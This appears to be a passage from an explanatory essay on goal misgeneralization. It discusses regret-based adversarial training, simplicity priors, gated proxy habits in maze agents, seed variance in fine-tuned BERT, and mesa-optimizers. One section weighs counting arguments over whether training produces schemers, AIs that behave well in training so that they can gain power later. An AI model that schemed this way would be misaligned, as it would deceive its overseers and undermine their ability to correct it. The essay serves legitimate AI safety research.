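Suppose, for example, that the redness of the floor and the greyness of the walls vary equally around their averages. In environment A, those averages are 3 and 1 when the mouse should stop, and −3 and −1 when it should continue. In environment B, they are 1 and 3 when it should stop, and −1 and −3 when it should continue. Each colour is more reliable in one environment than in the other, but their sum is equally reliable in both, because it always averages 4 when the mouse should stop and −4 when it should continue. A classifier can therefore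 use the sum to predict better than one that ignores colour, while still meeting the requirement in A and B.

A third environment would expose this if both averages were −1 when the mouse should stop, because the sum would then average −2, but not if both were 2, because the sum would still average 4. The theorem's mild conditions exclude coincidences like this, but designers who vary their environments in similar ways could produce them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes more generally that an incidental feature can look invariant when the environments don't vary the right factors.

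Later work reduced the number of environments needed when the mixing is linear. In *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) identify the invariant features directly from the statistics of the inputs. Their method still needs *d* + 1 environments if it uses only averages, but a version that also uses variances and covariances needs a fixed number, however large *d* is. This works because the spread of the environmental features can also change between environments in Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, and a change in spread can reveal many of these features at once. An extended paper, *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023), uses the averages for each of *k* possible labels and needs about *d*/*k* + 1 environments, or 11 for 100 features and ten labels. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) presents an algorithm whose required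 number of environments grows more slowly than *d*, though its linear model makes what the paper calls "fairly special assumptions".

These gains depend on linearity. A linear rule that relies on floor colour in one place relies on it everywhere, so it can't behave one way near the training data and another way further away. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a nonlinear rule that does. They draw a ball around the average environmental features of each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of that environment's examples. Inside the balls, their predictor uses only the invariant features, but outside them it uses all the features, as ordinary training would have taught it to.

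This predictor has the same form as a context-gated habit whose gate opens on anything unlike the training data. The proportion of training examples outside the balls shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows. With 100 features and one choice of radius, it is below four in a million, so the predictor's behavior outside the balls barely affects the training penalty. In a new environment whose averages are far enough from all the training ones, nearly every example falls outside the balls. If the environmental features there also point strongly enough to the wrong label, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time.

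Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists, and argue that the training objective will often favour it because it makes fewer errors outside the balls. They don't show that a network would learn it. Training environments that cover the whole range of environmental features would exclude it, but Rosenfeld and colleagues note that ordinary training should then do just as well.

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted to prove a guarantee for the nonlinear case but couldn't formulate a suitable condition on the environments. In their experiments, two environments were often enough. They reasoned that in such problems only the invariant features could give matching predictions in both environments. However, *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) reports, in a review of earlier work, that the method's practical penalty may not capture the intended invariance and that its gains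 over ordinary training often fail to reproduce. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) points out that in practice learners have only some of the environments and finitely many examples from each, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorems assume unlimited examples.

### Levels chosen by regret

None of these methods looks for the environments in which a particular agent goes wrong. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give this task to an adversary, a program that selects training levels where the agent earns much less than it could. They call the shortfall regret. For a policy π on a level θ, it is

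G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), with the maximum over all policies π′,

where V is the expected discounted reward. If the best route to some cheese is worth 0.9 and the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is 0.9. If walls cut the cheese off completely, no policy can earn anything and the regret is zero. An adversary that minimized the agent's reward would waste training on such impossible levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training against it can still produce goal misgeneralization.

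Their first theorem shows that training can fail to rule out a proxy goal when counterexamples are rare. Suppose the total reward on every level is between 0 and 1. A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels distinguish the proxy from the true goal by a margin *C*, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. Training maximizes average reward but can end with any policy within ε of the maximum. If α is at most ε, then one of these policies is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best possible reward there.

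The proof is that a policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing on the levels that don't distinguish the goals and at most 1 on those that do, so its average loss is at most α. With a tolerance of 0.05, a mouse can fail completely on 3% of its training levels and still pass. The theorem shows that such a policy is possible, but it doesn't show that training will produce one.

The second theorem replaces the average with the worst case. Training now minimizes the greatest expected regret an adversary can cause by choosing the distribution of levels, a criterion known as minimax regret. Because the policy can see the whole level, a single policy can be optimal on every level, so the minimum is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore earns within ε of the best possible reward in deployment on any mixture of the specified levels. The mouse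 that fails on 3% of levels no longer passes, and making those levels rarer wouldn't change that.

Conversely, a policy is within ε of the best reward under every mixture of levels only if its worst regret is at most ε. Minimax regret is thus equivalent to doing well on every level in the specified space. The theorem rules out a habit triggered only by brown walls if that space contains brown mazes with surplus keys, where the habit has high regret, but not if it contains only grey mazes.

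The guarantee also requires a correct reward on the distinguishing levels and an adversary that finds the levels where the agent's regret is greatest. If the adversary only comes within η of the greatest regret, the guarantee weakens by η. It weakens further when the agent can't see the whole level. Two mazes may look identical to the mouse but require different first moves, so no policy can avoid regret in both. If the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0.3, training doesn't push the mouse's regret below 0.3 in other levels, even where it could reach zero.

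### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three small grid worlds. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution from 0.001% to 10%, included 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. The table gives the approximate share at which agents trained on randomly sampled levels stopped pursuing the proxy.

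| Grid world | True goal | Proxy | Share needed with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels but successfully pursued the proxy on distinguishing levels. A few counterexamples can therefore leave the proxy largely in place, although 2% was enough to correct most of the proxy-seeking in CoinRun. Training for much longer helped slightly in the dish world.

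The researchers then added adversaries. A simple one stored levels on which it estimated that the agent had high regret, and repeatedly trained the agent on them. A more advanced one also randomly edited the stored levels and kept the variants with high regret. Once it had found a rare distinguishing level, it could make more of them, but in the main experiments no edit could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

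In the corner world, every adversary prevented goal misgeneralization when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, whereas random sampling needed 10%. The best adversary prevented it in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But this adversary relied on an algorithm that solved each maze to find the highest possible reward, which is rarely available in training. It could then easily estimate regret by subtracting the agent's recent average reward from that maximum.

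Without such a solution, an adversary must estimate the highest possible reward. The researchers used the highest reward the agent had ever earned on that level. This failed in the keys-and-chests world, where the advanced adversary did worse than random sampling. A level with ten keys and three chests offers few chances to score, so an agent that overcollects keys is unlikely to earn a high reward by luck. If it always opens one chest when it could open three, its best and average rewards are both 1. Its estimated regret is then zero, although its true regret, ignoring discounting, is 2. On an ordinary level with three keys, where it has opened three chests at best and averages two, its estimated regret is 1. The adversary therefore selects the ordinary level over the one that would correct the habit. Editing levels seems to have made this worse, since the advanced adversary did worse than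 the simple one that made the same kind of estimate.

In the researchers' maps of cheese positions, the region of failure shrank as counterexamples became more common. Better adversaries also shrank it, even when the share of distinguishing levels stayed fixed, but some combinations of adversary and share left part of the region in place.

Designers don't have to identify the proxy in advance to use an adversary. In a further experiment, the advanced adversary could prevent goal misgeneralization even when the original training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, provided that its edits could create them. But it can edit only what a level's description includes, which in the corner world is the layout of the walls, the mouse's starting point and the position of the cheese. If the description had no entry for lighting, no edits could create a dark maze, and a habit that appeared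 only in the dark would cause no regret in any level the adversary could search.

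## How inductive bias chooses among the surviving policies

The intended goal and a habit that appears only in dark mazes both survive training in lit mazes, so which one the mouse learns depends on its inductive bias.

### Odds that more levels can't change

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes this precise. Suppose each policy π has a prior probability P(π) before training, and let D be the training data. For any two policies,

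P(π₁ | D) / P(π₂ | D) = [P(D | π₁) / P(D | π₂)] × [P(π₁) / P(π₂)].

The first factor on the right compares how well the two policies fit the data. If they act alike on every training level, they fit equally well and this factor is 1, so their odds after training equal their odds before it. Adding more lit mazes may eliminate other policies, which makes both of these more probable, but the ratio of their probabilities stays the same.

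A common prior makes P(π) proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the policy's description length in bits. If the intended policy takes 40 bits and the gated habit takes 50, the odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of the intended policy. Swapping the lengths reverses the odds. In either case, a single dark maze with plentiful keys would rule out the habit.

Description lengths depend on the code, and a code with a single word for the gated habit, like "reep" in the earlier example, gives it a very short description. A fixed-length translator can convert programs from one general-purpose language to another, which limits how far their description lengths can differ, but the translator can easily be longer than ten bits. Solomonoff's theory of prediction applies a prior of this kind to all computer programs, and some see it as a foundation for Occam's razor. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff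 Induction*, questions that claim and argues that the theory fails to meet the two computability requirements that motivate it.

### Where gradient descent departs from the formula

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most improves performance on the current training examples. As with Bayes' rule, no adjustment depends on what reward the network would earn in a dark maze. If two settings of the weights produce the same behavior on all the training levels, the reward doesn't favor either.

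In one form of reinforcement learning, the resemblance is exact. Developers of language models often subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model π₀. The best policy is then

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(R(τ)/β),

where τ is a course of action, such as a complete answer, R(τ) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, describe this as Bayesian inference in which the reward serves as evidence. If the starting model is three times as likely to give one answer as another and both earn the same reward, the best policy keeps that ratio. But this covers only answers to the training prompts. The model's answers to other prompts depend on how the adjustments to its weights carry over.

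Unlike Bayes' rule, gradient descent may also give different results when the same data arrive in a different order. In the simplified version of Brown and Young's model, an agent that trains on a red ring and then a red cross ends with a weight of 1 for ring and 0.5 for cross. Reversing the order swaps these weights, which reverses the agent's preference between a blue ring and a blue cross. In trained agents, Brown and Young found that reversing the order could significantly change the final preferences when the two goals shared a feature, although order explained little of the variation across all their agents.

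A reinforcement learner also produces its own data. A mouse that heads for keys early in training mostly meets situations where it is holding keys, and this affects what it learns next. Gradient descent follows one path from one starting point, without comparing all the surviving policies. Once the network fits the data, the adjustments to its weights shrink towards zero, even if a much shorter policy would fit equally well.

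### What makes up the bias

Nobody writes down a prior for a neural network. Several parts of the training procedure do the job instead.

| Part of the procedure | How it could favour one surviving policy |
|---|---|
| Architecture and input format | The network detects a red floor more easily than a surplus of keys |
| Initial weights | Chance connections already respond slightly to one feature, and training strengthens them |
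| Optimizer | The size and form of each adjustment affect which solution training reaches |
| Pretraining | The network already counts objects, so a rule about the number of chests needs little change |
| Order of the data | A feature learned early does the work that a later feature could have done |
| Density of reward | The mouse reaches keys sooner and more often than chests, so it gets earlier feedback on a rule about keys |

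Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when they trained on a proxy for it. They compare this to evolution, which selects for descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

The influence of chance depends on the architecture. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which McCoy and other colleagues trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on an artificial dataset that fitted two different rules. Some types learned the same rule every time. Copies of other types differed, with some strongly favouring one rule and some the other.

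### Several meanings of "simple"

Researchers often summarize the bias by saying that networks favour simple solutions. Which of two policies is simpler can depend on how simplicity is measured.

Description length can conflict with computation time. "Try every route and take the shortest" is a short instruction that takes many steps to carry out in a large maze. A table of memorized routes is long, but looking up a route takes one step. A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it acts, so it may be unable to follow the shorter instruction.

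Another measure is the parameter norm, the overall size of the weights, which many training procedures keep small. In the earlier model of a gate on floor colour, the correction had to lower a score by 2, and the signal for a red floor was three times as strong as the signal for plentiful keys. A rule that uses only the floor needs a weight of −2/3, while one that uses only the key surplus needs −2. Each rule uses one feature, so their descriptions are about equally long, but the floor rule has the smaller norm.

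One can also measure a policy's share of parameter space, the fraction of all possible weight settings that produce it. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that simple goals fix fewer parameters and so occupy a larger share. If every parameter has 16 possible values, a policy that fixes three of them occupies 1/4,096 of the space, and one that fixes five occupies 1/1,048,576. Parameter share and description length often favor the same policy, but they can differ because a policy may have many implementations. Suppose one policy has a single program of 10 bits and another has 100 programs of 14 bits. The first has the shorter description, but random bits produce the second about six times as often.

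A reader of that post replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than the size of the region it ends up in. Some short rules are hard to learn. For example, "Collect keys only if the maze contains an odd number of them" is easy to state and quick to compute, but seeing any one key gives no information about whether the total is odd, so gradient descent has little signal to follow. The post proposes experiments on these ideas but reports none.

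Belrose and Pope add that an efficient code gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses. If "simple" means short in such a code, it just means likely, and calling a policy simple doesn't explain why a network learned it.

### Colour, shape and colour channels

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggested a bias towards colour. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to find out where that preference came from.

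They first noticed that the original test was flawed, because shrinking the image to the network's 64 × 64 pixel input hid lines about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler maze with pure colours and clear shapes, and trained 100 agents there to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the training levels.

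Most of these agents again strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. Most of the agents navigated as well as before.

This is probably because of how the network receives colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow object appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find the yellow line through either one. To an agent that uses the green grid, a green line looks just like the yellow line from training, while an agent that uses the red grid sees the gem because the green line doesn't stand out there.

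To test this, the researchers trained 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly. An agent's choice between the lines accounted for about half the variation in how strongly it preferred the gem to the red line (R² = 0.56). The researchers had expected a closer relationship, so the choice of grid may not be the whole explanation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, which suggests it had learned something about shape.

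Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the apparent preference for colour over shape came largely from an arbitrary choice of grid. Designers who think in terms of colour and shape could easily miss such a bias. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, so designers who trained only a few dozen would probably never see such a case. The researchers caution that their simplified maze may have been too uniform for agents to learn anything more general.

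In Brown and Young's more recent experiments, shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Of all the features, crosses influenced them most and black least. Brown and Young attribute this to the known biases of convolutional networks, which process an image in small patches. But Langosco and colleagues used the same type of network and training algorithm, also in mazes with coloured shapes, and their agent favoured colour. The type of network therefore doesn't determine whether an agent favours shape or colour, and details such as image size and the choice of colours may matter.

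The full version of Brown and Young's model describes such differences with a matrix S, which records how readily each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects another. If the weights start at zero, training on an object with features φ until it reaches a value of T gives an object with features φ′ the value

V(φ′) = T (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / ‖Sᵀφ‖².

Suppose T is 2, shape has a strength of 2 in S, colour has a strength of 1, and features don't affect one another. After training on a red ring, a blue ring is worth 2 × 4/5 = 1.6 and a red cross 2 × 1/5 = 0.4. In the model, the agent reaches the blue ring first in about 77% of the attempts in which it reaches either object. If the strengths were reversed, the same training would lead it to favour the red cross to the same degree.

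The agents' preferences were also orderly, although nothing in training required this. For each agent, Brown and Young used three quarters of the object pairs to score the objects. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore pursued some objects over others fairly consistently outside training. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so they could not measure how much of any one agent's preferences was due to chance.

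### A hundred copies of one language model

McCoy and colleagues found a similar effect of chance in language models. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, all from the same pretrained weights, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the initial weights of a small added classifier and in the order of the training examples.

On new examples like those in training, every copy was between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate. McCoy and colleagues then tested for a shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. The shortcut fails when subject and object change places, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The copies weren't perfect on the training task, so this isn't an exact case of policies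 that fit the data equally well, but their ordinary test scores barely reflected how much they differed on the swapped sentences.

According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the copies that used the shortcut and those that generalized better lie in separate basins. Basins are regions of weight settings that fit the training data well, separated by settings that fit it worse. Further training on the same data would therefore be unlikely to move a copy from one group to the other.

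Some variation between seeds is only noise from the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT, on another task. For the smaller model, error rates on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs, but the estimated standard deviation on the full distribution the test set was drawn from was only 0.21. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality. Test-set noise of this size could hardly explain a range from 0% to 66%.

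Other models have produced similar results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite 2022 work in which D'Amour and colleagues retrained models of several kinds with new seeds and found equal test scores but different performance on unfamiliar data. More recently, Dubiński and colleagues' inoculated copies of GPT-4.1 also varied widely from one training run to another.

### Counting the bad survivors

Bad surviving policies vastly outnumber good ones, but this alone doesn't show that training will probably produce a bad one. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* discusses an argument of this form about schemers, which are AIs that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. On this argument, many different goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, while an AI that doesn't scheme would need a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. There would thus be more possible schemers than non-schemers,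 so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. The number of functions that answer all 992 correctly has about 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions get nearly all the remaining problems wrong. Yet trained networks do generalize, and wider networks, which can represent more functions, usually generalize better.

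Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks with an extra term that rewarded mistakes on held-out examples. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Their weights were often close to those of normally trained networks, one of which scored 98.5% on the test. Ordinary training avoids these bad solutions even though they are close to the ones it finds.

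Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on the circle) and an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle.

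The mouse's policies raise the same difficulty. After training on the twelve badly chosen types of level from the earlier example, 1,048,576 policies survive if any policy is allowed, but only three survive if policies must be conjunctions. The intended policy survives in both cases. If all survivors are treated as equally likely, its probability is about one in a million in the first case and one in three in the second.

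### Replies to the overfitting comparison

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that Belrose and Pope count functions when they should count programs. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line. Only one line fits them, while countless functions memorize them, but many programs produce that line because a short program can be padded with comments and other useless text. If the program for the line takes 20 bits and a program for memorizing takes 500, then 2⁹⁸⁰ files of 1,000 bits begin with the first and 2⁵⁰⁰ begin with the second. Counting programs can therefore favour generalization, and it amounts to using the prior 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for a function.

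One of the essay's authors answered that this prior already assumes a lot about which programs are likely, and saw no reason why arguments about computer programs should apply to neural networks. Hubinger acknowledged that he had no airtight proof that deception is likely in networks. He was defending the style of reasoning, which works only with a suitable prior.

Carlsmith prefers what he calls a hazy counting argument, which says only that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so scheming deserves substantial probability without further reason to think training avoids it. Belrose and Pope think this still depends on indifference. Carlsmith replied that it might have been reasonable to give overfitting substantial probability before anyone had tested it, even though that prediction turned out to be wrong. He agreed that evidence about what training favours could quickly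 outweigh a count, and thought it more useful to look for that evidence than to argue about indifference. But he wanted to know which property of networks explains their success at generalizing, and whether schemers lack it. If the property is a bias towards simplicity, it might favour schemers.

Belrose and Pope also say that deep learning has a strong bias towards networks that generalize as people want, since otherwise it would have no economic value. Another commenter thought this misleading because people have learned to anticipate how networks will generalize, and when one generalizes badly, they collect more varied data and try again. If he is right, part of the success is due to the designers, who can correct only the failures they notice.

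The comparison with overfitting is also limited because success at addition shows only that networks generalize to new problems of the kind they trained on. McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT all did this almost equally well, but differed greatly on sentences that exposed the shortcut. Evidence against memorization is therefore weak evidence about which rule a network follows in an unfamiliar kind of level.

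On the other side, another commenter points to the success of a few randomly placed coins in CoinRun. Countless strange policies fit those levels as well as "get the coin", but the agents don't seem to have learned them, presumably because those policies are more complicated.

### Weighing the survivors

The underdetermination argument holds if some badly behaved policies fit the training data as well as the intended one, however many there are. How probable the bad policies are depends on their total prior weight, which reflects both their number and the weight of each.

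Take the same twelve types of level, and suppose a code first states the intended rule and then lists any exceptions to it. Each exception costs six bits, five to name one of the 32 types of level and one to announce the exception. A survivor with one exception then has 1/64 of the intended policy's weight, one with two exceptions has 1/4,096, and so on. The total weight of all 1,048,576 survivors is

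(1 + 1/64)²⁰ ≈ 1.36

times the weight of the intended policy alone. The intended policy therefore has a probability of 1/1.36, or about 73%, and the other 1,048,575 survivors share the remaining 27%.

Now suppose the three surviving conjunctions are equally short in the code, before any exceptions are added. Each then has a probability of about 24%, so the mouse is as likely to have the gated habit, stopping only for plentiful keys on a red floor, as it is to have the intended policy. Only the prior has changed, while the twelve types of level and the number of surviving policies are the same.

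## Whether one goal or a gated habit takes less to represent

A simplicity prior gives more weight to whichever surviving policy has the shorter description. Whether that is the unified goal or the gated habit depends on what each must contain and how much of that the network already has.

### The parts of each solution

To pursue a unified goal, a network must represent the goal, such as "open chests". It also needs a planner, meaning any procedure that chooses actions by comparing their outcomes. Both the goal and the planner must be linked to perception, so that the network can tell from the image where the chests are and whether one is left for a given key. A network with a gated habit needs the habit, the gate, and something to choose actions when the gate switches the habit off.

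Whether a gated habit takes less to represent depends on what controls the mouse when the habit is off. If the full intended policy takes over, the gated mouse has everything the unified mouse has, plus a habit and a gate, so its description is longer in any code that adds up the lengths of the parts. A gated habit can be shorter only if a policy with a shorter description than the intended one does well enough in the corrective levels. For the mouse, such a policy often will. If every corrective maze has ten keys and three chests, the mouse only has to stop after collecting three keys, because its old habit already includes opening chests.

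In an example with invented figures, the habit takes 100 bits, the representation of the goal 40, the planner 300 and the link from perception 60. A mouse that already has the habit then needs 400 new bits to replace it with a unified goal.

### Twenty exceptions or one shared feature

Suppose 20 yes/no features describe a level, so naming one of the 2²⁰ types of level takes 20 bits. The mouse's only choice is whether to stop at three keys or keep collecting, so the code can record an exception to the habit just by naming the type of level where the mouse should stop.

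With *m* counterexamples of different types, the list of exceptions takes 20*m* bits. The unified goal takes 400 bits however many there are, because it gives the right answer in all of them. Both take the same number of bits at 20 counterexamples, and with more than 20 the list is longer.

But listing the counterexamples is the least efficient way to represent a gate. If every counterexample has a red floor and no old level does, the rule "stop on red floors" fits them all. Naming one of 20 features takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, and one more bit records whether the feature must be present or absent. The gate therefore takes about 5.3 bits, however many counterexamples there are.

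| Types of counterexample | What sets them apart from the old levels | Cost of the gate in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No pattern, so the gate lists them | 100 |
| 20 | No pattern, so the gate lists them | 400 |
| 100 | No pattern, so the gate lists them | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | One feature | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | A combination of two features | 9.6 |

The number of bits needed to represent a gated habit depends much more on how far the set of counterexamples can be compressed than on its size. There are 3²⁰ conjunctions of the 20 features, so a code that treats them all alike needs at most 31.7 bits for any of them. A mouse could combine one such gate for each of twelve batches of corrections and still need under 400 bits.

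A short gate can still be a good one. If one of the 20 features is a surplus of keys, a gate on that feature also takes 5.3 bits, and it works on floors of any colour. The code gives no reason to prefer either gate.

The break-even point of 20 also depends on details of the code. A list of exceptions records their order, which carries no information. Leaving out the order saves log₂(20!) ≈ 61 bits on a list of 20 and moves the break-even point to about the 24th counterexample. Counting the whole finished policy, instead of only the new bits, lowers the break-even point to the 15th counterexample. The total for the mouse with exceptions then includes its habit, and 100 + 20*m* bits reaches 400 at *m* = 15.

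The code also treats all 20 features as equally easy to represent, although a network may detect a red floor far more easily than a surplus of keys.

### Levels from one generator

Designers can use a program to produce corrective levels in bulk, and all the levels from one program may share a mark, such as a texture, a size or a fixed number of keys. Running the program 100,000 times instead of 100 doesn't make the gate any longer. A second program with a different mark adds about five bits. Ten programs with ten different marks bring the gate to at most about 53 bits, far fewer than the 400 for a unified goal.

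Randomizing the features is more effective. If a feature takes a random value in each corrective level, the chance that it has the same value in all *m* levels is 2¹⁻ᵐ. With 19 incidental features and ten levels, the expected number that stay constant is 19/512, or about 0.04. Ten such levels would therefore usually remove every mark made from those features, including combinations, since a combination can mark all the levels only if each feature in it is constant.

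But if the old and new levels also differ in some way that nobody thought to vary, such as a slightly different shade of wall, a gate based on that difference still takes little to represent. A large set of corrective levels is strong evidence against a gated habit only if nothing except the need for correction distinguishes them from the old levels.

### Starting with a habit or with a planner

The comparison depends on what the network can already do. The table uses the same invented bit counts but includes only the new bits each solution needs.

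| Already in the network | Unified goal | Habit with a gate on one feature | Habit with 20 listed exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 105 | 500 |
| The habit | 400 | 5 | 400 |
| The planner | 100 | 105 | 500 |
| The habit and the planner | 100 | 5 | 400 |

If a mouse learned to plan before it formed any habit about keys, the unified goal takes slightly fewer bits to represent than the gated habit. If the mouse already has the habit as well, adding a one-feature gate takes far fewer bits than the unified goal. Even then, being able to plan reduces the number of counterexamples at which a list of exceptions takes more bits than the unified goal from 20 to five.

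Counting only new bits suits a learner that starts from an existing network and changes it as little as possible. A prior over finished policies counts every bit, including those already in the network, so the habit still takes 100 bits. Gradient descent fits neither description exactly, because it makes small changes to existing weights but may also shrink weights that no longer improve performance. The choice between the two counts matters because each extra bit halves a policy's probability under the prior 2⁻ᴷ.

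### Optimizers as compressed policies

Evan Hubinger and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) gives an influential argument that training will favour goal-directed networks. Some tasks need a complicated policy, but training algorithms tend to favour simple learned algorithms. A network can stay simple and still produce a complicated policy by searching for good actions instead of storing them. It then needs only a search procedure and an objective, and it can learn facts about its surroundings as it runs instead of getting them from training. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer.

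The essay *Goals and short descriptions* argues that a policy can be compressed into a short algorithm and short data about a goal, if applying the algorithm to the data produces the whole policy. Therefore, a search biased towards short policies is more likely to find an algorithm that is itself an optimizer.

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two noughts and crosses players, one that works out the best move from the rules and one that looks up every move in a giant table. Each of the nine squares can hold a nought, a cross or nothing, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. Storing one of nine moves for each would take about 62,000 bits, though many of these arrangements never occur in play. A search program of 500 characters at 8 bits each would take 4,000 bits. Both players make the same moves under the original rules. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the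 searching player still plays perfectly, but the table player loses to almost anyone.

For the mouse, one goal and a planner take fewer bits to represent than separate habits only if there are enough kinds of level. If each kind needs its own 100-bit habit, five kinds take 500 bits, compared with 400 for the goal and planner. One participant in an online discussion accepted the argument and expected search with a simple objective to emerge only from training on a very wide range of tasks, since general search has no advantage on a narrow task.

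Unlike a table or a large collection of habits, a gated habit is already a short rule, so the compression argument doesn't obviously count against it. The argument also favours a planner without determining the planner's goal. A planner can pursue "open chests, and collect surplus keys where the walls are brown" just as it can pursue "open chests", and the longer goal takes only a few more bits to represent. So a network could have a gated goal even if we knew it contained a planner.

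The comparison also assumes a description language in which a search loop takes the same few lines however often it runs, as in an ordinary programming language. A feedforward network sends its input through a fixed sequence of layers, so each round of search may need its own copy of the planner. Ten copies would take 3,000 bits instead of 300, and the unified goal would take fewer bits than separate habits only after 31 kinds of level instead of four. A network that feeds its output back in, or a language model that reasons in writing, can use the same weights at every step and avoid most of the extra bits.

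### Value systematization

The compression argument doesn't explain how a network with several motives would come to have one. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposes a process in *Value systematization* (2023). An agent systematizes its values when it learns to represent them as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo compares this to the way physicists treat Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, whose followers start with ordinary moral intuitions and come to care mainly about maximizing welfare. A mouse would systematize "take every key when keys are scarce" and "take three keys when there are ten" by treating both as ways to open chests.

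Systematization makes an agent's values simpler but may not preserve the old ones. Ngo calls the tendency to keep existing values conservatism, and he thinks an agent's development depends on how conservatism trades off against simplicity. Conservatism arises partly because gradient descent changes a network only a little at a time. This is close to counting new bits in the table above, though Ngo doubts that distance between weights is the right measure. A small change could turn an end into a means while barely affecting behaviour. If the mouse comes to want keys only to open chests, it will act as before in every maze where keys are scarce.

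Ngo's account also gives reasons to expect incomplete systematization. He thinks early general AI systems may be more conservative than people, because artificial networks have more room and more data than brains, so they have less need to save space. A network with a million 16-bit weights holds 16 million bits, so it could store a 100-bit habit and a long list of exceptions without running out of space, though it may still have an inductive bias against them.

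Simplicity can make a goal narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. He imagines an AI that has learned to value acquiring resources and is then trained where money is the only resource. The goal of acquiring money earns just as much reward there, and if it is simpler, the broader goal may disappear. Similarly, a mouse that began by wanting to open chests could end up wanting keys if it trained for long enough in mazes where every key was useful.

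On this view, how simple a goal is depends on the concepts the network already uses to predict the world. If the mouse's network represents whether a chest is left for each key, the intended goal may need only a short reference to that concept. The link from perception would then add almost none of its 60 bits to the goal's length. If the network has no such concept, a rule about floor colour could be shorter than the intended goal, even though people find it more arbitrary.

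A reader objected in the comments that an agent with several final values has no reason to replace them with a simpler value that generates them. The agent might use the simpler value for quick calculations, but it would check the results against its final values. Ngo answered that unsystematic values often don't clearly determine what to do when they conflict, so a capable agent has a reason to revise them. Another reader suggested that an agent could settle a conflict by adding a special case in which one rule overrides the other.

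Special cases of this sort amount to the same list of exceptions, which takes little to represent while conflicts are few or follow a simple pattern, but much more when they are many and varied. The objection about an agent's reasons applies less to the mouse, because gradient descent changes its network without its agreement. Ngo accepts that value systematization is very speculative. The closest parallel he finds in AI is grokking, a sudden improvement in generalization when training continues long after a network has fitted its data. Grokking concerns what a network has learned about a task more than its goals.

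### Goals that depend on the situation

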